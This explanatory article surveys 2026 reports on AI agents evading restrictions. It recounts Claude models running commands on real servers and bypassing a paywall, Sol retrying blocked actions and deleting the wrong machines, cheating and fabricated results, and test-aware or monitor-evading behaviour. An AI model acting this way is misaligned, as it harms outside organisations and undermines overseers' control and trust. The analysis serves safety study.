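In October 2026, Anthropic described actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites and servers without anyone intending them to. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude worked around a restriction in most of these cases instead of stopping. The company sorted the cases into four kinds:

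- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required an access token or a fee
- getting around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case in which Claude obtained vote totals that normally cost money, but did not access or change any voter registration records. Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact and that the behavior was much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

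Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic's review began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice system. Anthropic then added other runs where Claude could have reached the internet. It looked first for incidents as severe as the earlier ones, found none, and went on to milder cases. In October it was still checking a larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its staff's use of Claude, and its training environments.

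Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts or the share of runs affected. "Most cases" means most of the cases on a list of things that went wrong. The list would leave out a run in which Claude reached a login page and gave up, so the finding doesn't show that Claude works around most restrictions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because 98% of the scanned transcripts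 showed no sign of internet access, four in 481 million is not the rate at which Claude misuses that access.

After the October review, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Rijo reports that the new monitoring blocked every case the company had described, but the company already knew about those cases. Cutting off the internet is a much broader ban than blocking the websites involved, so the agent's nearest unblocked strategy can't be another website. It also rules out tests that need the live web to grade Claude on real tasks.

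### What agents did after a refusal

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes tests of what happens after a refusal. It compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and reports the results as shares of all runs. Both models ran without the extra safeguards that surround the released products.

One test used Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside a restricted part of the computer. When the second model blocks a command, it sends the agent an instruction to avoid substantively similar actions. Each run started just after a refusal. The agent passed if it ended the task or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried something similar or exploited a gap in the setup.

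At the highest reasoning effort, Sol accepted the refusal in 95% of runs and failed in 5%, nearly always by retrying something similar. It exploited a gap in 0.3% of runs. Astra never failed. The failures mostly fit the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy.

In another test, the refusal came from the environment, for example as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to do the forbidden action in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. Auto-review's message also rules out similar actions, while an error message may apply only to the action the agent just tried. This could explain part of the gap between 5% and 64%, but the tasks also differed.

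OpenAI includes results from a better comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave Astra hard, simulated security challenges in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The clearer rule cut the rate of these attacks by about 97%. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). Other language models simulated all the tools, and Astra often considered that the environment might not be real.

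OpenAI's own test of an unwritten rule, which placed an off-limits system next to very difficult security problems, had a different result. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The AISI result shows that a zero on one such test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

An agent may also substitute a similar action when nobody has refused the original one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI attributes such behavior to overeagerness and a tendency to assume that actions are allowed "unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". The user had given Sol an allowlist of three names, but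 Sol acted as if it were under a blocklist and treated everything else as permitted.

### What each kind of restriction costs

Developers of AI agents combine blocklists, allowlists, approval by a person and instructions to stop.

Filters that block dangerous topics work like blocklists and tend to catch harmless requests as well. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Because this inconveniences ordinary users, the company lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anthropic likewise accepts in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model's filters will stop some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

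Allowlists can apply to actions or to people. Codex's restricted area permits certain actions and sends some others to review. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards as Mythos 5.1, but gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted. Even a researcher with a legitimate project can't use Mythos 5.1 directly until Anthropic approves them.

An allowlist also has to match what the software enforces. In the four incidents Anthropic reported in September, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent tests for similar problems. Where the company had used its own isolation software, it found no model that broke through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find setup errors that models had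 used.

Human approval is the option with the most detailed measurements. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a list of situations where they must pause and ask the user. It tested the policy on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table shows how often the models caused unintended outcomes.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
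|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's unintended outcomes but made little difference to Astra, which was already more careful. It worked best on purchases, where an agent can easily recognize when to ask, whereas it can leak data without reaching a clear point at which to ask.

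These figures leave out the time people spend answering questions. An agent can also ask too often, and OpenAI has a separate test for agents that avoid work by requesting permission they don't need. Another OpenAI test combines safety and usefulness in one score by checking whether a coding agent can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. OpenAI had given earlier models extra warnings about this, but trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them so that it could work more independently. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both models scored 0.44 for avoiding overwrites and also completing the task correctly.

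The strictest approach ends the task after blocking an action. Anthropic uses a filter that detects attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent then can't try a variant, but a false alarm ends the whole task instead of blocking one step. Auto-review loses less work to false alarms because the agent may continue by a safer route, but it relies on the agent to recognize which routes are too similar to the blocked action.

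### Fixes that changed more than intended

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The company continued to bar work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. Unless Anthropic also decided to accept more risk, most of the original blocks had probably stopped requests it saw no need to refuse. The filter was too broad, but the case is not evidence that the model changed its behavior elsewhere in response.

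Changes to a model's training can have wider effects. GPT-5.6 Sol was more persistent than its predecessor, and in simulations of work inside OpenAI it more often took actions that a user would strongly object to. It sometimes cheated on tasks or made up research results. Such actions remained rare, but OpenAI suspects the added persistence was partly responsible for them. It noticed that these problems could be more pronounced when the instructions emphasized persistence, which supports that explanation.

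OpenAI then trained Astra to respect restrictions more reliably, after a security incident involving earlier models and the AI platform Hugging Face. To compare Astra with Sol, it had both models redo the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's as severe. Milder flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

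We would expect this increase if Astra had replaced one kind of overreach with another. However, the two models differ in much more than their training on restrictions, and OpenAI does not report results for a version of Astra without that training. The overall decrease is also hard to interpret because OpenAI identified misbehavior by examining the models' written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the decrease could be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed.

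### Rates that can't be compared

Published rates of agents breaking or evading restrictions range from under 0.01% to 64%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the lowest rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate between the two. The incident occurred during a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations.

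| Record | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview | under 0.01% | All outputs that Anthropic monitored |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | Runs that began after an Auto-review refusal |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) | Runs of one security test |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | Runs that began after a warning or error |

The lowest rate is a share of all outputs, including those in which the agent met no restriction. If only one output in 1,000 involved a restriction, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that the agent evaded 10% of the restrictions it met. A company can't use any of these figures to estimate how often its own agents will work around a refusal unless it knows how often they meet one.

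Companies also choose which incidents to publish and how much to disclose. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of affected organizations and some details, partly at their request. Rates from planned tests avoid this problem, but models may behave differently when they suspect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

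### Why an agent works around a rule

A workaround can come from optimization, a habit learned in training or a misreading of the rule. Anthropic first attributed the July incidents to a misreading, saying that Claude acted under "the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude had this belief after being told in its instructions that everything was a simulation.

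By September, Anthropic had tested this explanation on one transcript by editing it to make clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked them, so a misreading alone can't explain what it did. But Anthropic also found that the models never deviated from the exercise they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

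The edited transcript doesn't show whether Mythos 5 continued because attacking was still the best way to finish the exercise or because training had made attacking its usual response to such a task. Researchers could test this by changing the task so that the workaround no longer helps. An optimizer should then drop the workaround, while a model acting from habit should keep using it for at least a while.

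AISI's comparison of instructions is similarly ambiguous. Astra's violations fell from 12% to 0.4% when the rule became explicit. Astra may have mostly misunderstood what was allowed before then, or it may have understood the unwritten rule all along but broken it because its training had penalized only clear violations.
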